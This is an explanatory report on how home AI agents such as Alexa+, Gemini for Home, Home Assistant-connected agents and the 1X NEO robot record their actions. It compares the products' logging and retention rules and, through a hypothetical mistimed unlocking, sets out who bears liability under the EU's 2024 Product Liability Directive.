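# Accountability, Logging and Independent Audit of AI Agents in the Home

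## Home AI agents and the parties who answer for them

A home AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in a home, through connected devices, online services or a robot body. The best known are Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, voice assistants that run on large language models. Both control lights and heating, and Alexa+ also orders goods and books repairs. Some households instead connect a general-purpose agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to devices they already own. The first humanoid robots for private homes are also on sale. When an agent does something that nobody in the house wanted, several companies and people have usually contributed to it, and each holds a different part of the evidence.

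### What makes a home product an agent

A remote control sends the command assigned to the button pressed. A fixed routine sends a command when a condition is met. For example, it might set the hall thermostat to 20 degrees at seven in the morning. BGR's *3 Cool New Features Your Google Home Just Received In May 2026* (2026) calls Google's automations "if-then statements". With both a remote control and a routine, a person chooses the action in advance. An agent starts from a goal. If told to have the house warm when the family gets home, it must interpret "warm" and "the family", estimate an arrival time, pick the thermostats and send the commands. It may take different steps the next day.

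*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, defines a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Agenticness therefore depends on how hard the goals are, how complicated the surroundings are, how well the system copes with the unexpected, and how far it gets without human help. The paper draws no sharp line between agents and other AI systems, and home products show why, because they mix the two. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes a feature in which the owner describes an event in plain language, the model judges whether the camera footage matches it, and a routine then runs. Agents from outside Google can also now write and change a household's automations, according to Keverenge (2026), in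 *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, so a rule that runs at one o'clock today may result from a choice that an agent made weeks ago.

The distinction matters when assigning blame for a mishap. If a routine opens a door, an investigator can find the reason in its rule. An agent can respond to one instruction with many different actions, so the investigator has to find out how it got from the instruction to the action it took.

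### Three kinds of agent and what they can reach

Assistants that run devices and place orders have the most direct access to a household's money. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025) lists groceries from Whole Foods and meals from Uber Eats among the things Alexa+ can order. If an oven breaks, Alexa+ can find a repairer through Thumbtack, an online marketplace for tradespeople, arrange the visit and report back when it has finished, all without supervision. In 2026 Amazon added a wallet that pays for bookings by voice (Mehrotra 2026, *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*) and holiday bookings through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO (Wilmot 2026, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*). Amazon (2026) has also extended Alexa's physical reach by building a hub for lights, locks and thermostats into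 its $99.99 Echo Dot speaker, and counts "hundreds of millions" of customers for the new Alexa. Gemini for Home runs the same sorts of device and, on Google's top subscription, answers spoken questions about what the home's cameras recorded. Keverenge notes that when a request fits several devices, Gemini can now ask which one the user meant instead of guessing.

Amazon lets Alexa unlock the front door, while Google has been stricter with Gemini. When Alexa's unlocking feature appeared, Consumer Reports found that it was off by default, required a spoken PIN every time, and was disabled after three wrong attempts; eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa* still describes the PIN. The lock maker Schlage (2023) told its customers that Alexa routines could also include unlocking. A specialist on Google's support forum, moralesvicente, explained in 2025 that Gemini blocks actions that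 could compromise home security, such as opening a garage door.

The second kind is the agent that owners connect to their own home system. In September 2026 Google opened early access to Home MCP, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which AI models call outside tools. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can access every device in the home and the event history, although Google still blocks it from unlocking doors. The service is for subscribers in the United States on a $20-a-month plan and requires a fair amount of technical setup. Google's documentation warns of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

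What an agent can do in a home depends on the system it uses to reach the devices. Home Assistant is free software that a household runs on its own computer to control devices of many brands. According to PolicyLayer's *High-risk tools in HomeAssistant MCP*, one third-party connector lets an agent set the heating, open the garage, and lock or unlock doors. If an owner links the same front-door lock to both Google's system and Home Assistant, an agent might therefore be able to unlock the door through Home Assistant but not through Google.

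Mobile robots are the third kind. Robot vacuum cleaners are common and can do little harm. A humanoid can lift, carry and drop things, and it can turn a door handle that has no electronics in it. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, weighs about 30 kg and carries about 25 kg, according to manufacturer's figures repeated in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it in American homes at the end of 2026, with human operators steering it at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. While an operator controls it, NEO is less of an agent under the OpenAI definition than a speaker that books a repair by itself.

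Greater independence would also create problems. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. They cite a projection that around 82,000 humanoid robots will ship worldwide in 2026, for all uses, up from about 2,500 in 2024.

### Who has a hand in an action

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties: the model developer, the "system deployer" who builds and operates the product on top of the model, and the user. In a home, the deployer is usually the maker, the company whose name is on the agent. Home agents also involve parties beyond these three.

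| Party | Who it is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trains the underlying model, such as Anthropic for part of Alexa+ | How well the model interprets instructions and how cautiously it acts |
| Maker | The company that sells or operates the agent, such as Amazon or Google | Which tools the agent can use, when it must ask first, what it records |
| Device manufacturer | The company behind the lock, thermostat or camera, such as Schlage | Which commands the device accepts, and the device's own log |
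| Outside service | A business the agent deals with, such as Thumbtack or eDreams | Whether an order or booking needs a person's confirmation |
| User | The person who gives the agent its goal | The wording of the instruction and the permissions granted |
| Household | Everyone who lives with the agent, including people who never agreed to its terms | Whatever the account holder's settings allow |
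| Bystander | A guest, carer, cleaner or other non-user whom the agent affects or records | Almost nothing |

One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon supplies some of the models behind Alexa+, sells the agent, and owns grocery services that the agent orders from. Its subsidiary Ring launched a door lock in October 2026 (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring unveils first-ever smart lock with 4 unlocking methods*). Home Assistant leaves much of the maker's work to the owner. Its *Amazon Alexa Smart Home Skill* explains how owners can build their own link to Alexa, including a small piece of code that they run on Amazon's servers. If such an owner adds a connector that a stranger wrote, no single company answers for the finished product. A remote operator works on the maker's side, but someone investigating a broken vase would still need to know whether a person or the software was moving the robot's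 arm.

The last two rows of the table are the weak ones. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once somebody switches a home to Gemini, the assistant is immediately available to everyone there, and the home cannot go back to Google Assistant. Household managers decide whether guests and children may search the camera history. A lodger or a visiting nurse has no part in either decision.

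Control is split because the lock comes from one company and the agent from another, and a change by either can affect how the door works. In mid-2026 the lock maker Nuki was telling customers that they could no longer lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, because of Google's switch to Gemini and a limitation on actions that need a PIN.

Shavit and colleagues illustrate this problem with an invented case. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before a purchase, the user could have declined to let the agent buy things, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone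 who could not reasonably have prevented the loss. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they don't specify which one.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use these words interchangeably. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate them:

- Accountability is the goal. An examiner can determine whether the system complied with the rules that applied to it, and can assign responsibility if it did not.
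- Auditability is a property of the system. It produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
- Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

A home agent is auditable if it leaves enough evidence for an audit, whether or not anyone carries one out. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is close to true by definition in their sense of the word. But this doesn't settle who pays, because a law could require a company to compensate the victim even if nobody can reconstruct the event. An independent audit can also cover more than a single incident. Someone outside the maker examines a whole product or company against stated criteria, perhaps before anything has gone wrong.

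The evidence comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. An action record is a stored entry of what an agent did, when, on whose instruction and with what result. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out what to do, before or between its actions. Suppose an action record shows that the agent sent an unlock command at 13:00 under a scheduled task, and that the lock confirmed it. That is good evidence that the door was unlocked, but it doesn't explain why that hour was chosen. A reasoning trace might contain the sentence "the plumber is coming at one", which would suggest a misunderstanding, but it cannot prove that the bolt moved, or even that the agent sent the command. For audits, Nian and colleagues emphasize actions, which they take to include approvals and handoffs of tasks between agents.

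### A plumber at three, an open door at one

A hypothetical case illustrates these parties and definitions. In the morning, a resident tells the household's agent to let the plumber in at three. Everyone goes out, and the agent unlocks the front door at one. Before the plumber arrives, someone walks in and takes a laptop and some jewellery. Some of the stolen property belongs to a lodger who never agreed to the agent's terms. Among current products, this is easiest to imagine with an agent connected through Home Assistant, because Google blocks unlocking and Alexa asks for a PIN.

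Many different faults would produce the same open door. The model may have misread the instruction. The booking service may have sent a revised time, or another resident may have given a second instruction. Perhaps a camera automation took a courier for the plumber, or the connector mishandled a time zone. In every one of these versions the lock's own log could hold the same line, unlocked at 13:00. An inquiry therefore has to answer six questions:

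1. Who asked? The answer needs the instruction as the agent received it, and some way to tell one resident's voice or account from another's.
2. What did the agent perceive? Camera images, calendar entries and messages from the booking service all count, and they may sit with three different companies.
3. What did it do? This means the commands it sent and the lock's replies, including any failed attempts before the one that worked.
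4. Which software version ran? The maker may have updated the agent overnight, and the model developer or the lock's manufacturer may have changed something too.
5. Who could have stopped it? The maker might have required a confirmation, and the resident might have seen an alert on a phone, if there was one.
6. Who pays? The candidates include the maker, the lock's manufacturer, the resident and an insurer. If none of them does, the loss stays with the resident and the lodger.

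Five views of how to govern home agents start from different questions. The first is that the maker should pay for harm, since it sells the product and can best improve it. The second is that every agent should keep records that an outsider can verify. The third, modeled on cars, relies on event recorders, which save data from the moments around an accident, and on duties to report accidents. The fourth, modeled on electrical goods and connected devices, relies on independent testing and labels meant to catch faults before a product reaches a home. The fifth, which draws on data protection, is that the household should control what the agent may do and the agent should record less.

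## What home assistants and robots record today

The main home systems all keep some history of what happened in the house, and the owner can usually open it in an app. Most record what people asked for separately from what the devices did. An inquiry into the open front door would need both records and a link between the unlocking at 13:00 and the morning's instruction, but the histories mostly lack that link. Amazon, Google and Apple publish their rules for keeping records mainly on undated help pages, so someone looking into an event from last spring cannot tell from those pages how long the company was keeping records at the time.

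### Alexa

When somebody speaks to Alexa, the device sends a recording to Amazon's servers, where software turns it into text and acts on it. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe a feature called Review Alexa History, which lets the account holder play the audio, read Alexa's transcript of the request, and see the reply. Amazon recommends using it to find out what went wrong after a mistake, such as a misheard word. Related requests appear together as one "chat". According to Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History*, the account holder can filter the list by date, device or profile.

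Owners can have Amazon delete recordings, transcripts and typed requests after 3 or 18 months. Amazon counts from the last request in a chat, so it keeps a chat longer if somebody keeps adding to it. Owners can also choose not to save recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio once it has processed the request, but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in the chat. Amazon does not say when it deletes the data of owners who choose none of these options.

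Not saving audio makes it harder to show which resident gave a command, such as a request to unlock the door. Alexa's optional voice ID, which tells residents apart, stops working when a household protects its privacy by not saving recordings.

When a user deletes an Alexa request, Amazon may keep some of the data that resulted from it. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* lists what the company may keep, including product searches, shared attachments and "records of actions Alexa took in response to your requests". Silicon Republic's *Amazon keeps some of your Alexa data indefinitely* (2019) reported that Amazon, after questions from the US senator Chris Coons, had confirmed keeping some data after users deleted their audio. Amazon needs some of this data to deliver an order or ring an alarm, but it gives no time limit for keeping the action records and doesn't describe any single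 place where an owner could read them. After a deletion, the company may therefore hold evidence about an incident that the household no longer has.

If a user tells Alexa to report an issue, or taps the thumbs-down icon, Amazon also keeps a copy of the transcript, even if the user later deletes the original. Someone who expects a dispute might report an issue to preserve the transcript, although Amazon would hold the copy. Deletion does not remove data that the developers of add-on "skills" have stored, or change any models that Amazon has already trained on the data. People review what Amazon calls an "extremely small sample" of interactions to correct the software.

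Amazon keeps a separate Smart Home Device History for locks, thermostats, robot vacuums and other connected equipment. Alexa may receive a device's status even when nobody uses Alexa, for instance when somebody turns the thermostat by hand. The app shows the last 30 days, and Amazon will send older entries on request. For devices from other companies, the owner can delete the whole history at once or have Amazon delete it automatically after 3 or 18 months. With automatic deletion, Amazon may still keep summaries, such as the fact that the heating usually goes down at night.

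Alexa sometimes acts without a request. Its Hunches feature uses device states, location and other signals to suggest actions, and it can carry out some of them automatically, such as switching off the lights when everyone has left. Some of these automatic actions are on by default. An owner who wants to know why the lights went off has no request to check, and Amazon does not say whether the device history identifies changes Alexa made automatically.

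Purchases leave the clearest records. Orders from Amazon appear in the Alexa app and in the account's order history. For purchases through another company's skill, the app shows only "certain transaction details". Amazon refunds digital content bought by accident only if the request arrives within seven days, so owners need to check these records promptly.

### Google Home

Google stores what people said to Gemini in Home History and logs events in the house in a separate Activity list.

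Google keeps Home History for 18 months by default, according to its help page *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. A user can change that to 3 or 36 months, stop automatic deletion or turn Home History off. While it is on, Google uses the contents to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. Google saves the requests to the accounts of people who have enabled Voice Match, its speaker recognition feature. The page doesn't cover what happens to a request from a guest whose voice Gemini doesn't recognize.

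Google Home's Activity list includes camera sightings, smoke alarms, breaking glass, doorbell rings and thermostat events. It also includes changes of permission for linked services, which might help show when somebody gave an outside service access to the home. Activity from other companies' lights, appliances and media devices appears only for subscribers to Google Home Premium, so two households with the same lamps can have different records of them.

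The deletion rules differ too. A user can delete a single request from Home History. Google lets a camera's owner delete its entire video history but not individual events, and doing so does not remove clips the owner saved separately. The camera rule is better for an inquiry, because an empty history is easier to notice than one missing entry.

Google (2026) began a general rollout of lock history for the Nest x Yale Lock in its Home app on March 2, 2026. Google keeps that history for up to 60 days, during which other members can still see the activity of someone who has left the home. The older Nest app showed 10 days, according to Google's *Learn about Nest × Yale Lock History in the Nest app*. When et3 asked on Google's forum how to export the entries (*Download Next x Yale lock data*), a volunteer expert replied that no such feature existed.

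In April 2026 Google also added AI descriptions to the camera timeline for subscribers to its top plan. The descriptions make a long history easier to search, but each one is a model's interpretation of the footage. If a model misidentified a courier as the plumber, it could open the door and then repeat the error in the timeline, so an investigator would have to watch the video.

Google does not mention the model's version in its descriptions of either record. The nearest substitute is its public release notes, which Google writes with Gemini's help and warns may need correcting. In the entry for May 5, 2026, Google says it has fully rolled out Gemini 3.1 and fixed a problem with mixing up AM and PM when setting alarms. A user whose alarm went off twelve hours late in April could find a possible cause in the notes, but could not tell from them which version was running at home that day,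 because updates reach homes at different times.

### Apple Home and SmartThings

Apple keeps less data. *View smart home accessory activity in the Home app* describes up to 30 days of history for locks, garage doors, alarms, sensors and some thermostats. Recorded camera footage is separate. For a door, the history shows when it was unlocked and by whom, according to *View activity history for accessories in Home on Mac*. Apple encrypts all of it end to end, so the company cannot read the entries or train a model on them. It also could not supply them to an insurer or confirm that the household's copy is genuine.

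Owners and residents can see the history, but guests can't, so a lodger could look up who opened the door only if the owner had added them as a resident. The owner, or a resident with permission to edit accessories, can turn Activity off, which permanently deletes the whole history for everyone. Someone with a reason to hide their part in an accident may therefore be able to erase the record. Apple also warns that power or network failures can cause events to be lost, and it does not describe a way to export them.

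Apple's Adaptive Temperature feature, which arrived with iOS 26, changes the thermostat when people come and go, and it records something close to a reason. According to Apple's *Manage Activity History logging for Adaptive Temperature in the Home app*, the history logs each automatic change and whether the home was in its "home" or "away" state, without naming anyone. It may also log that the state changed because the software predicted that someone would arrive. If the heating came on at noon in an empty house, that entry would point to a wrong prediction.

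The best-known figure for how long SmartThings, Samsung's home system, keeps events is seven days, and it comes from the system's user forum. In the thread *Why can't I view more than 200 events in database?*, a user wanted three-month-old lock entries to check whether a contractor had been in the house on a particular date. Another user answered that SmartThings kept events for seven days at most, partly to protect privacy, and that anyone who wanted a longer history had to download it regularly. A second thread, *Events Log History Limit to 7 Days?*, gives the same limit. These posts are old, and Samsung may have changed the limit since.

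A reply in *Basic questions about Smartthings hub, edge and sensors* explains that the data is stored in Samsung's cloud. People with some technical skill can query it through a programming interface, according to *Smart Things Tracker Location History*. The data isn't always available, however. In *History of devices not updating/working?*, a user found about a week of history missing, and it came back after an hour of restarting the app.

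### Home Assistant

Home Assistant keeps the most detailed records of any of these systems and gives the owner the most control over them. The software writes every change in a device's state to a database on the household's own computer. Home Assistant's *Recorder* sets the default retention at 10 days and deletes older entries every night at 04:12, though the owner can choose a longer period. Home Assistant's *History* describes an exception for numerical readings, whose hourly statistics the software never deletes automatically. With the default settings, a family could look up how warm the hall was two years ago but not who unlocked the front door two weeks ago.

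The Activity panel, formerly called the logbook, lists changes and often their causes. According to Home Assistant's *Activity*, a user can filter for changes made by a person, an automation, a script or an integration (a link to another product or service), and export the result as a spreadsheet file. Changes without a known cause are listed under "Other", and changes made through a user account that isn't linked to a person are listed under integrations. It is therefore better to give an agent its own account, which would list its changes separately from the residents' changes. The changes of an agent using a resident's account would presumably appear as that resident's.

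Each time an automation runs, the software also saves a trace, which here means a log of program steps rather than a model's reasoning. It shows what triggered the automation, which conditions held, what each action did and how the owner had configured the automation at that moment. An investigator can open the trace from the entry for the unlocked door. But according to Home Assistant's *Testing automations*, the software keeps only the last five runs of each automation by default. A run that stops immediately because a condition wasn't met still counts as one of the five, so an automation that runs often can overwrite the trace an investigator needs within minutes. A power cut erases every trace saved since the last restart. Downloaded traces can also contain passwords and people's locations, which makes them awkward to hand to an insurer.

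Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting Assist* describes a debugging view that shows each stage of a spoken command, from speech recognition to the spoken reply. In *How can i increase the amount of traces for assist?*, Mika complained that the software stored too few of these traces and had no visible setting to keep more.

The database belongs to the owner, who can stop recording, delete the entries for one device or add entries by hand. A testing tool can also change the state shown for a device without affecting the device itself, so the owner could probably make the history show an unlocking that never happened. These features suit software for people who like to tinker, but an outsider would want a second record from another source, such as the lock's manufacturer. For Schlage locks, Allegion's *How to Access Lock History Through the Schlage Home App* describes a separate history in Schlage's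 own cloud, with the times and the person responsible.

### An agent that wrote down its reasons

*An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes an August 2026 prototype that went further than any of the commercial histories. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to Home Assistant. About once a day, the agent reviewed 30 days of data from one person, Rezaee, on sleep, steps, phone use and bedtime routines. It could then add, change or remove the automations that sent reminders to Rezaee's phone, with a limit of three reminders a day.

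The agent ran eight times between August 14 and 20 and made one change. In the first three runs it found no clear pattern and left the settings alone. On August 16 it found that days with fewer steps tended to go with shorter sleep, so it added an afternoon reminder to walk. In the last four runs it kept the reminder, noting that too little time had passed to judge the effect. After every run the agent saved a record of the data it examined, any missing data, the pattern it considered, its decision and reasons, and any changes or errors.

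This log would help an inquiry because it includes runs in which the agent did nothing, so investigators can tell a decision not to act from a crash. It also records where an automation came from. Home Assistant's trace can show that a reminder went out because the clock reached a set time, and the agent's log can show why the agent created that reminder days earlier.

The log also has limits. Rezaee and Boccagno tested whether the system ran as planned, not whether the reminders improved sleep or the decisions were good. The agent wrote its own explanations, so if it misread the data, the explanation could be wrong too. What the agent records depends on a plain-text instruction file that the user can edit, and the fields listed in the paper do not include the model's version. The test covered eight runs with one reminder, which is less demanding than controlling a lock. Still, two researchers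 got an existing agent to keep a readable decision log in an ordinary home system, so large makers should be able to do the same.

### Robots and their remote operators

1X's humanoid NEO can open a door by itself but needs help with longer tasks. Owners can schedule chore sessions in which an employee at the company's California headquarters controls the robot and sees and hears through it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that the first buyers must agree to this arrangement, and that its official purpose is to collect training data. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told customers that the product cannot improve without their data. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reported that 1X had not specified which functions would work at launch without human help.

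The company has offered some assurances. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement, apparently from 1X, that it does not sell the data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* reports that operators need the owner's approval, see blurred images of people and must stay out of zones the owner has marked off.

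These promises all concern what an operator may see or do, and none gives the owner a record. To settle who broke a vase, the owner would need the start and end times of each session, some identification of the operator, and the times when control passed between person and software. The video that 1X collects for training might answer the question, but the company whose employee or software caused the damage would then hold the best evidence. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) classes the remote operation as a privacy hazard and reports no actual harm as of October 2025.

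If an owner connects a robot vacuum to Alexa, the vacuum's status and use may enter the same 30-day device history as the lock's. The manufacturer may keep a separate record under its own terms. Tuya's technology runs inside many brands of home device, and its *How long can the device history be kept?* (2026) tells customers that each product's manufacturer decides how long records last and how many the device's control panel can store.

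### The records side by side

The table covers the assistants and home systems. "Not described" means that the maker's help page on that record gives no answer.

| Record | What it holds | Who can see it | How long it lasts | Export | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa request history | Audio, transcripts, typed requests, replies | Account holder, Amazon, human reviewers for a small sample | 3 or 18 months if the owner chooses; transcripts 30 days if no audio is saved | Through a data access request | Removes the request; Amazon may keep records of the resulting actions |
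| Alexa device history | Status and use of connected devices | Account holder, Amazon | 30 days in the app, older entries on request | Amazon sends it on request | Removes the history all at once; the manufacturer's copy may remain |
| Google Home History | Requests to Gemini | The user, Google | 18 months by default | Not described | Removes single requests or everything |
| Google Activity list | Camera, alarm and device events; other brands' devices need a subscription | Users of the Home app | 60 days for the Nest x Yale Lock; not described for the list as a whole | None for the lock, according to a forum expert | Removes a camera's whole history; other events vary |
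| Apple Home Activity | Locks, alarms, sensors, some thermostats | Owners and residents, but not guests or Apple | 30 days | Not described | Turning it off erases everything |
| SmartThings history | Device events | App users, with data in Samsung's cloud | 7 days, according to old forum posts | Through a programming interface | Forum posts don't cover it |
| Home Assistant Activity | Changes and, where known, their causes | Users of the household's own system | 10 days by default | Spreadsheet file | Owner can remove entries for one device |
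| Home Assistant traces | Each step of an automation | Users of the household's own system | Last 5 runs of each automation by default | Data file | Newer runs replace older ones |

### The open door in Alexa and Home Assistant

Suppose the household in the plumber case used Alexa, and Alexa responded to the morning's instruction by scheduling a routine that unlocked the door at one. If the owner saves recordings, the request history is strong evidence of who asked and for what. Anyone with access to the account can hear whether the resident said "three", read whether Alexa understood "one", and see what it replied. Without saved recordings, only the transcript remains, and for just 30 days. Nobody could tell from a transcript containing "one" whether Alexa misheard or the resident misspoke.

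The device history would then show the door unlocking at 13:00, and the lock manufacturer's record could confirm it. It is harder to establish what information the agent used, because Alexa can draw on calendars, emails and attachments, but Amazon does not describe any list of which of these it consulted for a given request. If the plumber's firm had emailed a new time, the owner would have to find that email and guess that Alexa had used it. Amazon also does not describe any record of the software version, although it may automatically update the firmware of some connected devices on a manufacturer's behalf. The household's settings show whether anybody could have required a further check, provided nobody has changed them since the door was unlocked.

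The records of an agent connected to Home Assistant have nearly the opposite strengths. Suppose that the agent created an automation to unlock the door at one. For ten days afterwards, the Activity panel would show that the door was unlocked and which automation unlocked it. Unless later runs had replaced it, the trace would show the exact time setting and the absence of any condition such as "only if somebody is home". These records would cover what the automation did and show that it lacked a safeguard that could have stopped it. But the trace begins when the automation runs, so it would not include the morning's conversation, which the agent's provider may hold, or the agent's reason for choosing one o'clock. A log like the one in the sleep prototype would fill much of that gap, if whoever set up the agent had asked for one.

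The records in either product don't establish who should pay. They could show that Alexa misheard a clear instruction, or that an owner gave an agent unrestricted control of a lock, and either fact would matter to a court or an insurer. The lodger whose laptop is gone may not be able to see these records, because the Alexa history belongs to the account holder and the Home Assistant database is on the owner's computer. In some countries people have a legal right to request data about themselves, but the lodger would need to know which companies to ask, and to ask before the entries expire.

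## The case for making the maker pay for harm

Even if good records showed that Alexa heard "one" when the resident said "three", the resident and the lodger would still bear their losses unless some rule made another party pay. The first of the five views is that the maker should pay. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* that an injured person should not carry the cost alone, because buyers cannot check whether a product is safe before they buy it. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, said in an October 2026 debate, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). She wants AI companies to answer for harm as the charger's manufacturer would.

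Supporters also predict that makers will prevent harm if they have to pay for it. As an invented example, suppose an agent unlocks doors in a million homes without asking for confirmation, which leads to ten burglaries a year costing €4,000 each. A maker that has to pay for them loses €40,000 a year, so it will add a confirmation step if the programming and the annoyance to customers would cost it less. A maker that pays nothing has only its reputation to protect. The maker knows the product and can choose between safeguards such as a PIN, a phone alert or a ban on unlocking empty houses, so a regulator doesn't have to. The maker also has a reason to keep records, since it may need to show a court that the resident said "one".

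### Which products the European directive covers

The fullest legal version of this view is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that businesses first supply or use in the EU after December 8, 2026. (Some summaries still give the original date of December 9, which the EU corrected in May 2026.) Liability is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless.

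A claimant first has to establish that the product is covered by the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which now lists software by name. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the act, add that software counts whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. They also mention voice assistants that control other products. The directive treats such a service as a component of the product it works with if the product's manufacturer controls the service.

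Most speakers and locks now in people's homes will stay under the 1985 law because they were on the market before the deadline. But an update can count as a "substantial modification" if it changes what the product does in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. The product then counts as newly supplied on the day of the update. A speaker from 2022 that gains the ability to unlock doors in 2027 might therefore come under the new law, but one that only gets a new voice would not.

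The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a business. If a volunteer wrote the connector that mishandled a time zone, households that run it in Home Assistant have no claim against the volunteer under the directive. But a company that builds the same connector into a product it sells is liable for the connector's defects.

### Whom to sue

The claimant can sue the maker, including a company that puts its name on an agent somebody else built. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable, which for a home agent could be the model developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If there is neither, the claimant can sue the company that warehouses and dispatches the product. A shop is liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the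 EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

Liability is harder to assign when products from different brands are connected. A manufacturer is liable for a service it has agreed to connect to its product, but according to the recitals, making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not by itself count as agreement. A company whose lock accepts commands from any agent is therefore probably not liable for a defective agent. It could still be liable if the lock itself is defective, and a court deciding that has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products in a smart home.

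### Getting hold of the maker's evidence

The lodger in the plumber case could not open the Alexa history or the Home Assistant database, but would have a better chance of getting evidence in court. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can obtain an order for the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The maker can also request evidence from the claimant, which in a home could mean camera footage.

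Under the recitals, disclosure includes new documents that the company compiles from its existing evidence. A timeline drawn from several server logs would be an example. National laws may differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order new documents, whereas Finland's limits orders to how a company presents evidence that already exists.

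A company can disclose only the evidence it still has, so if Amazon deleted the transcript of the morning's instruction after 30 days, a court order in the third month would come too late. The directive also leaves evidence held by outsiders, such as the plumber's booking service, to national law. A maker that expects its logs to look bad might delete them early, which weakens the prediction that liability will make companies keep records. But a maker without logs would struggle to rebut the presumptions that help claimants. And where another law requires a product to keep logs, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems, a court must presume that a product that cannot keep them is defective.

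### Proving a defect

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage (such as a cybersecurity duty under the Cyber Resilience Act), or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

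Another presumption was written for complicated technology. If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

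Lawyers who advise companies think the directive's presumptions are far-reaching. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive leaves "obvious malfunction" and "excessive difficulty" undefined, and that Sweden reads the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland have dropped "excessive" from their drafts, which may make the presumption easier to obtain there.

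Strict liability still depends on what counts as a defect, and here the comparison with the phone charger is weakest. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because people know that voice assistants mishear, a maker could argue that one misheard word is not a defect, which a charger maker could hardly say of an explosion. The claimant would do better to argue that a system known to mishear people should not unlock an empty house without checking first.

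Several recitals support the claimant on this point. Listing a product's possible errors in a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Courts should allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration and the behavior of children. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm the behavior causes, so arguing that it never programmed the behavior is a poor defense.

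### What the maker can say in reply

The maker of an ordinary product can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defense fails for software the maker still controls. A maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so it is liable for a bad update and for failing to provide one needed for safety. The maker does have a defense if it supplied a safety update that the owner never installed.

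A maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Finland rejects this defense, while Germany and Sweden chose to keep it. The defense may matter a lot for AI agents, since developers often cannot predict a particular error. But developers have known for years that models make errors of this general kind, and a court may decide that this knowledge is enough to defeat the defense.

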